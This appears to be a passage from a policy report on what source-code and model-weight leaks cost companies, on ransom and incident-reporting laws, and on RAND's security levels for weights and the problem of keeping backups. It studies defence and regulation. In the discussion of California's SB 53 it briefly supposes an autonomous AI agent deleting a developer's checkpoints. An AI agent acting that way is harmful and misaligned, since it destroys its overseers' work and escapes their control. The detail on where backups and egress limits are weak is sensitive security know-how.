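In October 2021 an anonymous user posted 125 gigabytes of files from Twitch, Amazon's live video site. The user claimed the files contained all of Twitch's code and its history (Fortune, 2021). Twitch said a change to a server's configuration had let an outsider in (Digital TV Europe, 2021).

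In September 2022 Arion Kurtaj, a member of the group that had stolen data from Nvidia, published about 90 clips from Rockstar Games' unfinished sixth *Grand Theft Auto* game and threatened to release its source code. In January 2023 hackers stole the code of two games and an anti-cheating system from Riot Games, the maker of *League of Legends*. SC Magazine reports that they demanded $10 million, which Riot refused to pay.

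| Harm | CD Projekt | Twitch | Rockstar | Riot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | New systems and more security staff, no total given | No figure | $5 million, plus thousands of staff hours | No figure |
| Delay | A patch about a month late, an annual report 20 days late | No figure | No figure | At least two updates to the game |
| Lost sales | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Cheating or new attacks | No figure | No figure | No figure | The company expected a higher risk |
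| Share price | Down 4% to 6% during the day | Amazon owns it | Take-Two owns it | Tencent owns it |

### The cost of the break-in

Rockstar's $5 million is the only total for any of the four. GamesRadar's *The GTA 6 leak cost Rockstar $5 million* reports that the company gave this figure to the court that dealt with Kurtaj and counted staff hours separately. At $250 an hour, which matches the salary used earlier for AI staff, 5,000 hours would add $1.25 million. The $5 million is Rockstar's own account of its losses, with no public breakdown. Engadget's *Teen GTA 6 hacker sentenced to an indefinite hospitalization* reports that Kurtaj's lawyers pointed to the success of the game's trailer. That success is good evidence that the leak did not reduce interest in the game, but it is irrelevant to what Rockstar spent on recovery.

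CD Projekt did not say how much the breach cost. According to its *Security breach update*, the company redesigned its core network, bought new firewalls, replaced its remote-access system, cut the number of privileged accounts and enlarged its security team. Its general and administrative costs rose by 28 million zlotys ($7.6 million) in the first half of 2021 compared with a year earlier. That increase may include some of the rebuilding costs, but it also includes many unrelated ones.

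The delay at CD Projekt is better documented. On the day it announced the attack, the company still expected to release a large patch for *Cyberpunk 2077* that month, but two weeks later it postponed the patch to late March. South China Morning Post's *Cyberpunk 2077* carries a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that most employees had been unable to connect to the company's network since the attack and had to send their computers in for checks. According to CD Projekt's *Current report no. 10/2021* (2021), the company moved its annual report from 30 March to 19 April because it needed to restore systems, investigate the attack and change the network.

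Riot's delay was shorter. The attack disrupted the systems it uses to build new versions of its games. Sportskeeda's *League of Legends source code stolen and held for ransom* lists two character updates that were delayed. Video Games Chronicle's *Riot says League of Legends source code has been stolen* quotes the company as saying it expected to finish repairs within the week and return to its normal schedule.

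Nearly all of this harm came from the break-in and would have occurred even if the thieves had never read the code. CD Projekt's staff could not work because their network was down, and Rockstar would have had to investigate an intruder whatever he had copied. Paying to keep the code secret would not have recovered those costs, so a victim deciding whether to pay should leave them out of L, the loss from publication. The $10 million demanded from Riot would have been worth paying only if publication threatened much larger losses than any of these companies has reported. If payment lowered the chance of publication by 10 percentage points, for example, those losses would have to exceed $100 million.

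### Sales and cheating

People rarely need leaked source code to pirate a game, although it might help them. CD Projekt (2021) told investors that players had bought 13.7 million copies of *Cyberpunk 2077* by the end of 2020. Anyone who wanted to pirate the game could copy one of those instead of building it from source code.

CD Projekt's accounts don't show a loss from the theft either. CD Projekt (2021) reports that revenue rose by 29% in the first half of the year. The report's section on unusual factors behind the results covers the game's launch and the cost of improving it, but not the attack. This suggests that any effect on sales was too small to single out, though it doesn't prove there was none. Sales of a new blockbuster could hide a modest loss, and some customers may have been waiting for the late patch.

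Cheating is a more direct risk of publishing a game's code. A cheat is a program that gives a player an unfair advantage, such as by revealing opponents who should be hidden. Cheat developers normally have to work out by trial and error how the game stores such information, and source code removes much of that work. The code of an anti-cheating system also helps them by showing what the system looks for. GamesRadar's *League of Legends dev held to ransom over stolen source code* quotes Riot saying that any exposure of source code can make new cheats more likely. The company prepared to release fixes quickly. The stolen anti-cheating system was old, which would have limited the damage, but there is no published count of cheaters before and after the theft.

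Twitch said the impact on its customers was minimal. The statement does not cover Twitch's own costs or the embarrassment of streamers whose earnings became public. As in the Nvidia leak, people outside the company can be harmed in ways that its accounts do not show.

### What a share price can measure

Share prices appear to measure losses that a company can't or won't report. CD Projekt's shares were down 6% at 270 zlotys late on the day it announced the attack. With about 100 million shares, that fall reduced the company's market value by roughly 1.7 billion zlotys ($470 million), more than the 1.2 billion zloty budget for making and marketing *Cyberpunk 2077*.

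The stolen code cannot explain a fall of that size, because CD Projekt still owned its games and could keep selling them. Investors had other reasons to sell. MyBroadband's *CD Projekt shares fall after hack* (2021) quotes one analyst who expected delays to patches and new content, and another, Kacper Kopron, who expected little effect from illegal sales of the stolen games and was more worried about leaks of future products. The shares were also unusually volatile. They had fallen by about a fifth in the 11 days before the announcement, and the drop on the day was only the largest in a week.

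Economists deal with this noise by using event studies. They first estimate from past trading how a share usually moves with the market, then calculate the part of its movement on the day of the news that the market does not explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

In this equation, a is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and b is how strongly the share responds to the market. If a is 0 and b is 1, and the share falls by 4% on a day when the market rises by 1%, the abnormal return is −5%. Other news about the company could still have caused that, so the economists average the abnormal returns of many companies in the hope that unrelated news cancels out.

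Averaging over more companies makes it possible to detect a smaller fall in share price. If unrelated news moves each share with a standard deviation of 3% a day, the uncertainty in the average of n companies is 3% divided by the square root of n. With 36 companies it is 0.5%, just small enough to distinguish a real fall of 1% from chance.

An event study of code theft would therefore need dozens of listed companies that had lost code but no personal data, because investors may also react to possible lawsuits and fines over the data. None of the four thefts meets these criteria, and the only market evidence from them is one day's trading in one volatile share. CD Projekt's attacker also had access to employees' passport details, and the Twitch files included payments to streamers. Riot found no evidence that the thieves had taken player data, but it is not listed separately from Tencent,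 a much larger company.

### Why stolen code is hard to use

Code is only one part of a working business. According to *Twitch data leak exposes source code and creator payout reports* (Kerr, 2021), the person who leaked Twitch's files wanted to encourage competition in online video. But a competitor would also need servers that can carry live video around the world, engineers who understand the code, and above all streamers and viewers willing to move. No major competitor is known to have started from the leaked code. Riot changes its games so often that a stolen copy of their code would soon be out of date, and whoever held it would have to make every later improvement alone.

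Legitimate companies also have good reason to avoid stolen code. Using it could expose them to copyright and trade-secret lawsuits, and a court could make them withdraw a finished product. Even reading it is risky, because a company whose engineers have seen a rival's code will struggle to prove that they later had the same idea independently. These companies are the ones with the money to exploit the code, so their caution lowers the price a thief can get.

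The attempted sale of CD Projekt's code gives some idea of that price. TweakTown reports that the auction may have raised as much as $7 million, which would be only about 4% of what CD Projekt spent on developing *Cyberpunk 2077*, and the buyer would have received the code for other games as well. But the sale may never have happened. Input reports that the sellers claimed to have accepted an offer from outside the forum, though they might have said the same to save face if nobody had bid. In June 2021 CD Projekt said it had reason to believe that stolen data was circulating online, and a buyer who had paid millions for exclusive use would have had little reason to let that happen.

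The leaks may have caused harm that nobody measured. A competitor that learned something useful from stolen code would keep quiet about it, and the victim would see only that the competitor's product had improved. Copyright law also does not deter cheat makers and other criminals from using the code. The four cases are good evidence that a code leak need not ruin a company, but they cannot show how much competitors gained.

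### The accidental publication of Claude Code

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code. No intruder was involved, so the case shows the effects of publication separately from those of a break-in.

Customers normally download a compressed version of Claude Code that is hard to read. Version 2.1.88 also included a source map, a file that helps programmers trace errors back to the original code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that the security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file on 31 March and that people copied the code to GitHub within hours. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that the code was more than 512,000 lines long and that users had made over 40,000 copies by the time Anthropic had it removed.

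Anthropic confirmed the leak of Claude Code's source code and blamed human error. The leak exposed the harness, which is the software around the model that gives it instructions, connects it to other tools and limits what it may do. Part of Claude Code's ability comes from this harness, so a competitor could study it to improve its own product. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reports that the leak exposed neither customer data nor the weights of any Claude model.

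The obstacles that protected Twitch were weaker for Anthropic's harness. A competitor already has the capable model that a harness needs and can adapt the design to it. Fear of lawsuits did not stop tens of thousands of people from copying the code in public, although a large company's lawyers would probably be more cautious. However, the harness was already less secret than the weights before the leak, because customers had the compressed version on their computers. Nolan also reports that Anthropic had exposed the code of an early version in February 2025.

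VentureBeat (2026) calls the leak a "strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property" but does not estimate the loss. It reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $19 billion at the time. A 1% loss would be $190 million a year, far more than Rockstar's recovery cost, but it would be almost impossible to detect because Anthropic's revenue had roughly doubled in a few months. We can say only that the leak did not cause an obvious commercial disaster.

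### Weights without their makers

Weights do not depend on the people who made them in the way that Twitch's code does. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that a thief with a frontier model's weights can run or adapt the model immediately, without further research. The thief still needs hardware, but much less than the developer used for training, since even Llama 3.1 405B runs on a single server. Stolen weights also don't need regular updates to keep working, although they lose value as better models appear.

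Fear of lawsuits would only partly protect developers. A well-known company could hardly sell access to a stolen model openly, because customers and the original developer could compare its answers with the original's. The company might still use the stolen model privately, for example to generate training data for its own model, which would be much harder for an outsider to prove. States and criminals have less to fear from civil courts.

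The small losses reported by games companies are therefore a poor guide to the losses from a leak of weights. They are more relevant to a leak of the billing code that TeamPCP sent Mistral as a sample, because that code is of little use to anyone who doesn't have Mistral's customers.

### Training recipes that fit in a conversation

Code that describes how to train a model falls in between. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. The term covers methods used during and after training, as well as ways of running the finished model, including harnesses like Claude Code's. Their work draws on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts.

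Some insights need tens of thousands of lines of code, which a thief would have to copy much like any other program. Others fit into a few sentences, and the experts noted that some of the most important could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Their example was the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models. An egress limit sized to stop someone copying terabytes of weights would not prevent such a leak.

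A stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and skilled engineers to apply it, so a small criminal group could do little with it except sell it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek shows both how much money good techniques can save and how many resources they still require. It reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, but that excluded earlier research, and analysts cited in the RAND report put the company's spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

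For a developer that already has those resources, a stolen insight could be worth more than a single stolen model, because it can apply the insight to every model it trains later. Using the insight also carries less legal risk than using stolen code. The developer's engineers can write their own version from a description and claim the idea as their own, leaving no copied lines for a court to compare. In many cases this is still trade secret theft, but the victim would struggle to prove it.

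Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not try to put a price on such a theft, but one of the figures they cite allows a rough calculation. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Over a year, that reduces it to

2^(−12/8) ≈ 0.35

of the original amount. A rival that was a full year behind and stole everything it had missed could match a training run that would otherwise cost it $490 million, the estimate for Grok 4, for about $173 million. It would save about $317 million on the first run alone.

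That is close to an upper limit for one run. The rate averages over many techniques, and a competent rival already has most of them because researchers published them openly. A single insight would account for only a small part of the saving. Its value also depends on how soon others would have found it independently, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call its shelf life. If rivals would discover a technique within three months anyway, a thief gains only on the runs it starts before then.

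Paying an extortionist might stop the public release of a short training recipe, but an attacker who has read the recipe can delete every file and still remember how it works. Payment also cannot remove the knowledge from anyone the attacker has already told.

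## Laws on ransom payments and incident reports

A ransom payment may be illegal even if it makes financial sense. A company that refuses to pay may still have to report the attack to several governments. Most of the relevant laws apply to any large business, and the few that apply only to AI developers mainly concern stolen weights.

### Paying someone on a sanctions list

US federal law does not generally forbid private companies to pay ransoms, but it does forbid them to deal with people and groups under US sanctions, some of whom are ransomware criminals. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces these sanctions, and its *Updated Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2021) names several sanctioned attackers, including North Korea's Lazarus Group and the Russia-based gang Evil Corp.

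Liability is strict, so OFAC can fine a company for paying a sanctioned group even if the company had no reason to know who it was paying. For a large payment, the maximum civil fine is twice the payment. A US company that paid a sanctioned group $25 million, the amount FulcrumSec demanded, could be fined up to $50 million. A criminal conviction requires proof that the company broke the law wilfully.

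Victims rarely know who is extorting them. Nobody has publicly identified JADEPUFFER, for example, and TeamPCP is a loose network. A negotiator can compare the attacker's Bitcoin address with the addresses on OFAC's sanctions list, but finding no match does not prove the payment is legal. Sanctions rules also apply to the insurers, banks and negotiators who help a victim pay, so any of them may refuse to take part.

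A victim can ask OFAC for a licence to pay, but OFAC refuses by default. Reporting the attack is more useful, because OFAC treats a full report to the authorities soon after discovery, and continued cooperation, as significant reasons for leniency. It gives similar credit for good security before the attack, including offline backups. A company that did all this and still paid a sanctioned group would be more likely to receive a private letter than a public fine.

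The advisory explains existing law and has no legal force of its own. In *OFAC Makes Waves in Fight Against Ransomware, but Practical Effects Unclear* (2021), Davis Wright Tremaine doubts that the advisory would deter many payments, because most have no apparent link to a sanctioned person. That is probably true of most victims, but a link that was not apparent when they paid can still lead to a fine.

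### Britain's planned ban and Australia's reporting duty

On 3 December 2026 the UK government announced that it would ban public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure from paying ransoms. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) says the ban will go into the National Security Bill, so the ban is not yet law. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the announcement included no timetable or explanation of how the government would enforce the ban. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) cites a BBC report that the ban would also cover extortion over stolen data alone and that offenders could face fines.

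It is unclear whether the ban would cover an AI developer. The government plans to tell infrastructure operators privately that they are covered, and will not publish a full list. Britain has counted data centres as critical infrastructure since 2024, so a developer that runs its own data centre in Britain might be covered, while one that rents computing power from a cloud company might not.

Medium and large organisations would also have to report ransomware attacks within 72 hours of discovering them, and again after 28 days. They would have to disclose any payment, but only after making it. The government's plan of July 2025, which Pinsent Masons describes, was stricter because businesses outside the ban would have had to tell the government before they paid. Martin (2026) points out in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that officials could have used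 the warning to stop payments that broke sanctions law.

RUSI's *To Fight Ransomware, Turn to Incident Response Professionals*, a commentary from the British security think tank, warned that the earlier plan would leave small companies dealing with a confusing set of agencies and legal requirements while criminals held their networks hostage. It suggested encouraging victims to hire accredited experts, who could check for sanctions and advise on alternatives to paying. That would help companies that want to obey the law, but it would not give officials a chance to stop a company willing to make an illegal payment.

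Since 30 May 2025, Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 has required businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million, and those responsible for critical infrastructure, to report a ransom payment within 72 hours of making it. The law does not ban payments or require a report from victims who refuse to pay. Officials concentrated on educating businesses until the end of 2025 and have since moved towards enforcement.

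### Whether bans reduce attacks

Supporters of a ban argue that a victim who pays protects itself but helps fund the next attack, and has little reason to consider the harm to others. If criminals know that a group of organisations cannot pay, they should have less reason to attack it.

This argument depends on attackers knowing who is banned from paying ransoms, which is harder because Britain's list is unpublished. A government spokesperson did not respond when Martin's outlet asked how the ban would deter attackers who cannot tell whether it covers a victim. The secrecy is less of a problem for schools and hospitals, which are easy to recognise as public bodies, than for private infrastructure companies.

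Critics also doubt that criminals choose their victims so carefully. Help Net Security describes a 2025 RUSI workshop with 38 participants, including security chiefs, insurers and officials. Some argued that most attackers are opportunistic and do not specifically target Britain, and that Britain probably has a single-digit percentage of the world's victims. If it had 5% and the ban covered a fifth of them, the ban would remove only about 1% of the gangs' income, assuming that covered victims pay as much as others.

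The ban could also push attackers towards companies that are still allowed to pay. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might* makes this argument and says better security should come first. Many AI developers would still be allowed to pay. However, the shift would be small if attackers really are opportunistic, so critics cannot fully rely on both objections.

There is little direct evidence on whether payment bans deter attacks. North Carolina and Florida already ban their public bodies from paying, so the British claim of a "first-of-its-kind" ban is true only at the national level. Researchers could compare attacks in those states with attacks in similar states without bans, but many victims never report attacks, and a ban may make them more secretive. Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* reports that 60% of respondents to the UK government's consultation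 expected a ban to deter attacks on the organisations it covers, but this figure measures opinion rather than the effect of a ban.

Payments have fallen without widespread bans. Help Net Security cites figures from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, showing that victims paid about $820 million in 2025, the second annual fall in a row. Fewer than 30% of victims paid, the lowest rate on record. In the same year, a record 43% of British companies suffered a cyberattack, according to the Cabinet Office. That figure covers all cyberattacks, so it does not prove that ransomware increased, but it is a reason to doubt that lower payments quickly reduce attacks.

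A ban would also harm some victims much more than others. James Neilson of the security company OPSWAT told Infosecurity Magazine that it could criminalise desperate victims or leave those who obey it with long and expensive disruption. This objection is strong if an attacker has encrypted an AI developer's only checkpoints of a frontier run, because a working decryption key could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It is much weaker if the attacker only threatens to publish a copy, because the developer would be paying for a promise that nobody can check. A ban limited to data extortion would therefore harm victims less, though attackers might respond by encrypting files as well.

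### Concessions other than money

Lapsus$ demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source, instead of demanding cash. If a developer met a similar demand, the concession might count as a ransom payment, depending on the law and on what the developer conceded.

Australia's act covers any "payment or benefit" to the extortionist, and government guidance says this includes benefits other than money. A developer that gave an attacker its weights would have to report doing so. It is less clear whether a developer would have to report withdrawing a model to meet an attacker's demand. The withdrawal would benefit an attacker who sells a competing model, but an activist might gain only satisfaction from it.

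CIRCIA, the US law on incident reporting by critical infrastructure, defines a ransom payment as money or any "other property or asset". Model weights probably qualify, but switching off a model to meet an attacker's demand probably does not, because it transfers nothing to the attacker.

US sanctions generally prohibit supplying goods or services to a sanctioned group, as well as paying it, so sending weights privately to such a group would probably be illegal. Publishing the weights is harder to classify, because sanctions law exempts some published information and the developer could argue that it had dealt with the public and not with the group. Relying on that argument without advice from OFAC would be risky. Britain has not published the wording of its ban, so it is not yet clear whether the ban would cover either concession.

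Extortion statutes criminalize the demand, not the victim's compliance with it. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers threats to damage a computer or leak stolen information to extort money or any "other thing of value", which should include weights and source code. The Hobbs Act, an older federal extortion law, requires an attempt to obtain property. The Supreme Court has held that the property must be something the extortionist could take over, and that depriving the victim of it is not enough. A demand for weights meets that test, but a demand to withdraw a model probably doesn't. The attacker would still have committed a crime by breaking in.

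English blackmail law is broader in one respect, because it also covers demands intended to cause the victim a financial loss. A demand to withdraw a profitable model could therefore be blackmail even if the attacker gained nothing.

### Reporting rules for any large company

Companies listed in the US must disclose a cybersecurity incident in a public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule took effect in December 2023, and Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* lists it among the duties still in effect.

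The SEC rule covers harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, so it can apply to deleted checkpoints as well as stolen ones. Whether a loss is material depends partly on the company's size. By the earlier estimate, losing a week of training on a large cluster might cost $67 million, which may not be material to one of the world's largest companies. A leak of its best model's weights is more likely to be material.

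The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the attack. The company may not delay that decision unreasonably, but executives cannot judge an incident they have not heard about. Austin's *Whose data breach is it anyway?* cites a survey of 200 security professionals in which 48% said they had kept at least one material incident from their leadership within the year. The security company VikingCloud ran the survey, so it had an interest in finding a problem.

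Criminals can also use the SEC's disclosure rule as leverage. In November 2023 the ransomware group AlphV complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose an attack, although the rule was not yet in effect.

CIRCIA, which Congress passed in 2022, will require companies to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The reports will be confidential rather than public, and neither duty applies until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and then a target of May 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the review was still under way on 11 November.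 National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) reports that the version of the rule CISA proposed in 2024 would cover about 316,000 organisations. These include companies in the information technology sector that are too large to count as small businesses, so the rule would almost certainly cover frontier developers. A company would have to report a substantial loss of availability even if nothing was stolen, and a ransom payment even if the attack itself was too minor to report. But CISA has received many complaints about the proposal's breadth and could narrow it.

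The EU's NIS2 directive sets shorter deadlines. A covered company must send its national authority an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that notification. For cloud providers, either a direct financial loss above €500,000 or the theft of trade secrets can make an incident significant. Destroying checkpoints could easily cause a loss that large, and secret weights should count as trade secrets.

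NIS2 covers cloud computing, data centres and several other digital services, but it does not list AI developers as a category. A developer that rents out computing power is clearly a cloud provider, but one that only sells answers from its model is harder to classify. EU countries apply the directive through their own laws, which several passed late.

### Whether AI rules cover destroyed weights

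The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Under the code, developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of weights or a cyberattack, to the EU's AI Office.

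The mention of cyberattacks should cover serious cases of deletion and encryption, and the code does not require anyone to have been hurt. But the five days start when the developer learns of its model's involvement in the incident, and that wording fits a model that takes part in an attack better than one whose files are the target. A developer could argue that its deleted checkpoints were not "involved" in the incident, although this argument would be weak if the weights had also been stolen.

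California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a much narrower definition. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers unauthorized access to, or modification or exfiltration of, a frontier model's weights. A California Assembly committee analysis shows that the incident must also result in "death or bodily injury". *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that legislators added this condition by amendment. An attacker could therefore steal a frontier model's weights and threaten to publish them without creating any duty to report under this clause.

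The list does not include deletion. Encrypting weights modifies them, and an outsider who deletes them must first have gained unauthorized access, so both acts would probably be covered if someone was injured. Deletion by an employee with permission to open the files is a harder case, because the access was authorized and deleting a file is not obviously the same as modifying it.

The injury condition also weakens the act's emergency deadline. Developers normally have 15 days to report, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that they have only 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A theft of weights does not count as a critical safety incident until someone has been hurt, so a developer that learned a thief was about to use its model in an attack would have no duty under the weights clause to warn anyone.

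The act also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can include more than $1 billion in property damage. Losing every checkpoint of a leading 2026 model could cost that much, but deletion by an ordinary intruder would not meet the definition, because a frontier model must play a part in causing the harm. Deletion by an autonomous AI agent might meet it. Even then, the duty to report might fall on the developer of the agent's model and not the victim.

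A checkpoint from early in a training run may not yet count as a frontier model under SB 53, which defines one as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Llama 3 405B used 3.8 × 10²⁵, so it would never have reached that threshold, although it is above the EU's.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered theft of weights and unauthorized access to them, even without an injury, if the incident gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the act close to SB 53 and appear to have copied its injury condition, so New York's shorter deadline may make no difference in most thefts.

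| Rule | Stolen weights | Encrypted or deleted weights | Injury required | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Covered | Probably covered, as a serious cyberattack | No | 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | Covered | Encryption covered, deletion probably covered if an outsider did it | Yes | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Covered | Probably the same as California | Apparently yes | 72 hours |

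An intruder who deletes a model's weights may have copied them first, and the developer may need weeks to find out. If the developer has to report only confirmed harm, the authorities lose that time to prepare for a leak. Leaving deletion out of public-safety laws makes some sense when no copy survives, because the model can no longer hurt anyone.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized "modification or transfer". The requirement does not mention loss, so a developer could describe its protections against theft without saying anything about backups.

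### One attack, hour by hour

Suppose a frontier developer listed in the US has customers in the EU and has signed the EU code. At 9 a.m. on a Monday in December 2026, its engineers find that someone has logged in from outside and deleted every checkpoint of the current training run. At noon, a message arrives with a genuine sample of the weights of the company's best model. The sender threatens to publish the rest in seven days unless the company pays. On Wednesday afternoon, the executives decide that the incident is material. The table counts hours from the discovery and assumes no public holidays.

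| Time | Who must hear about it | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 a.m. (hour 0) | Nobody yet | An early report to the FBI or CISA is voluntary but would count in the company's favour with OFAC |
| Tuesday 9 a.m. (hour 24) | A national authority in the EU, with an early warning | If NIS2 covers the company |
| Thursday 9 a.m. (hour 72) | The same EU authority, in more detail | If NIS2 covers the company |
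| Thursday 9 a.m. (hour 72) | An EU data protection authority | If the attack put EU residents' personal data at risk |
| Thursday 9 a.m. (hour 72) | The US Department of War | If the company is a cleared defence contractor |
| Thursday 9 a.m. (hour 72) | CISA | Only once CIRCIA's final rule is in effect |
| Saturday noon (hour 123) | The EU's AI Office | Because the company signed the code and learned of the theft at noon on Monday |
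| The second Tuesday (day 8) | Investors, through the SEC | Because the executives decided on Wednesday that the incident was material |
| The third Tuesday (day 15) | California's Office of Emergency Services | Only if the theft has led to a death or injury |

If NIS2 does not cover the company, the attack exposed no personal data and the company does no defence work, its first compulsory report is due on Saturday. The AI Act would still require a developer that had not signed the code to report serious incidents without undue delay, but would not set a fixed number of days. Meta, for example, declined to sign in 2025.

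The attacker's deadline is noon on the second Monday, a day before the SEC filing is due, so the company could negotiate for the whole week without telling investors. It could delay the filing if the US Attorney General decided that disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety, which is plausible if publicity might help others find the stolen model. The filing can leave out technical details that would hinder the response.

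Before paying a ransom at noon on Friday, the company would need to check for sanctions. Once CIRCIA is in effect, it would have to tell CISA about the payment by noon on Saturday. If it also did enough business in Australia to meet the turnover threshold, it would have to report the payment there by noon on Monday. It would probably have to make the same two reports if it handed over another model's weights instead of money.

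If the company refuses to pay and the attacker publishes the weights, California's reporting duty could arise much later. For example, if someone used the leaked model to injure a person a year after the theft, the company would have 15 days from discovering the connection to report the incident.

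## Keeping backups of weights that must not be copied

California's SB 53 and the best-known advice on protecting weights both focus on theft and contain little about backups. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommends keeping weights on a few tightly controlled systems, because a thief needs to reach only one copy.

Advice on backups conflicts with the need to limit copies of weights. The 3-2-1 rule, which the photographer Peter Krogh popularised in the 2000s, is to keep three copies of important data, on two kinds of storage media, with one copy off site. An off-site copy of model weights might expose a developer's most valuable secret to theft, but a developer that guards only against theft could lose months of training in one fire.

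### What the five security levels say about copies

RAND lists 38 attack vectors for reaching a model's weights, from guessing a password to seizing a data centre by force. It covers only theft, copying and imitation of the weights, leaving their integrity and availability out of scope, though it says protecting these is also important. It mentions NotPetya and the ransomware WannaCry only as examples of how attackers get into computers by exploiting software flaws or stealing passwords.

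Backups appear mainly as a weakness. One of the 38 attack vectors is a less secure extra copy, such as a backup or a checkpoint left over from training. Attackers have used such copies to steal other kinds of data, including Uber's user data, which they took from database backups that the company had protected less carefully than the originals.

The five security levels build on each other, so a developer at SL4 also follows the rules for SL1 to SL3.

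| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main rules on copies of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights and log who opens them |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Keep weights on servers and never on laptops, and monitor every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Use a few centrally managed locations, let at most 20 people make copies, and give no outside service access |
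| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Use physically separate systems that can send out only about 5% of the weights' size a year |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Cut the systems off from outside networks, let out at most 50 gigabytes a month, and allow no way to recover a lost key |

SL1 also calls for "backup and recovery tools", but RAND means tools that help IT staff remove compromised devices and accounts. SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, a standard for US government contractors, which requires companies to keep any backups confidential but does not require them to make any. SL4 includes controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud services, which requires regular backups and a second storage site. A developer at SL4 should therefore have backups, but RAND does not explain how to reconcile them with its limits on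 copying.

The rules allow more than one copy. SL3 allows separate copies for training, research and serving customers, and SL4 allows several protected systems that each hold the weights. Making another full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security. They can approve a set number in advance, so a weekly backup would be possible.

SL5 leaves much less room for error. If someone loses the key to the weights, RAND accepts that the data is "lost forever", because any system for recovering keys would also give a thief another way in. RAND also said in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve SL5.

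### Later work on SL5

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a first draft of a standard for this level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft lists availability as an objective alongside confidentiality and integrity. It also notes that a state may want to stop a rival from having advanced AI, which is a motive for destroying weights as well as stealing them.

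The draft adapts a NIST catalogue of security controls but omits the section on contingency planning, which covers backups. This omission is less serious than it looks because the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips, and the complete standard will build on government baselines that already require backups.

The draft does allow a developer to move a backup off site. Under it, developers keep weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building and have a hardware limit on outgoing data. A developer can have several enclaves but cannot connect them directly, and must use encrypted physical media to move anything too large for the limit. A courier could therefore take a backup of one enclave's weights to another enclave.

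RAND's version of SL5 is stricter and would not allow an ordinary backup disk to leave the building. Storage media that leave the isolated network can hold at most 1% of the weights' size, or about 8 gigabytes for Llama 3 405B. The only exception is a sealed device that can run or fine-tune the model but can never release its weights, and RAND knew of no such device for AI models.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design to protect the confidentiality and integrity of weights in SL5 buildings that run finished models. Losing such a building would be expensive, but the model would survive if the developer had a master copy elsewhere. Training sites are more worrying because a single fire could destroy a model and everything needed to rebuild it. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes these sites as an unprecedented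 concentration of value, with weights, algorithms and training data in one place.

Developers' own policies add little about backups. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it announced limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its security recommendations on RAND's levels. Both focus on theft. The companies almost certainly have backups, since machines fail so often during training, but outsiders cannot tell whether they would survive an attack. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a detailed description would help a thief find the copies.

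### The conflict in numbers

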